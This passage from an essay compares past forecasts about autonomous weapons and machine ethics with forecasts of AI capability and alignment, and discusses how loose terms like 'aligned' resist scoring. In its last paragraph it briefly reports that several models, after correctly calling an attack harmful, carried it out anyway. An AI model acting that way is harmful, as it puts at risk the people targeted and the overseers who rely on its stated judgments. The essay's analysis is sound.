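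Assuming that machines will arrive late is also a poor way to forecast AI capability. Predictions that something would not happen were usually right about weapons and machine ethics, but a forecaster who relied on that pattern in 2022 would have agreed with the superforecasters about AI's performance at the mathematical olympiad and been badly wrong.

The effect of fast progress on alignment is less clear. More capable models might do much of the research, as OpenAI hopes, but fast progress would also leave less time for it, and OpenAI warns that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. *AI 2027 Tracker* found that, in April 2026, most capabilities were behind the scenario's schedule, while several security and safety developments were ahead of it. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own about a year before the scenario had an AI do something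 similar. This is one person's grading, but it suggests that risks and capability milestones need not arrive in the order a forecaster expects.

The weapons record is also too small to justify adjusting the dates in alignment forecasts. Only two predictions came true late, by about two and five years, and those that never came true have no delay to measure.

The comparison is stronger for how people word and score their claims, because the same checks apply however fast the technology moves. "Aligned" is as loose a term as "ethical" was for robots, and a forecast that doesn't define it can't be scored. Readers still need to separate targets from forecasts, since journalists reported OpenAI's goals as a prediction, much as earlier writers turned Congress's goal into a mandate. It is also still sensible to ask who judged a result a success and what they stood to gain.

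The difference between a demonstration and reliable use may matter even more for AI than it did for weapons. By 2025 Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features, or internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would make 30 million at most 3% of the total. Tests of behavior have a similar gap, since several models that correctly called an attack harmful then carried it out. After a weapon is demonstrated, officials still have to decide whether to field it, which gives them time to find such failures. A company can release a model widely within days of testing it, so a premature claim that the model is aligned could affect millions of people before anyone outside the company has checked the claim.
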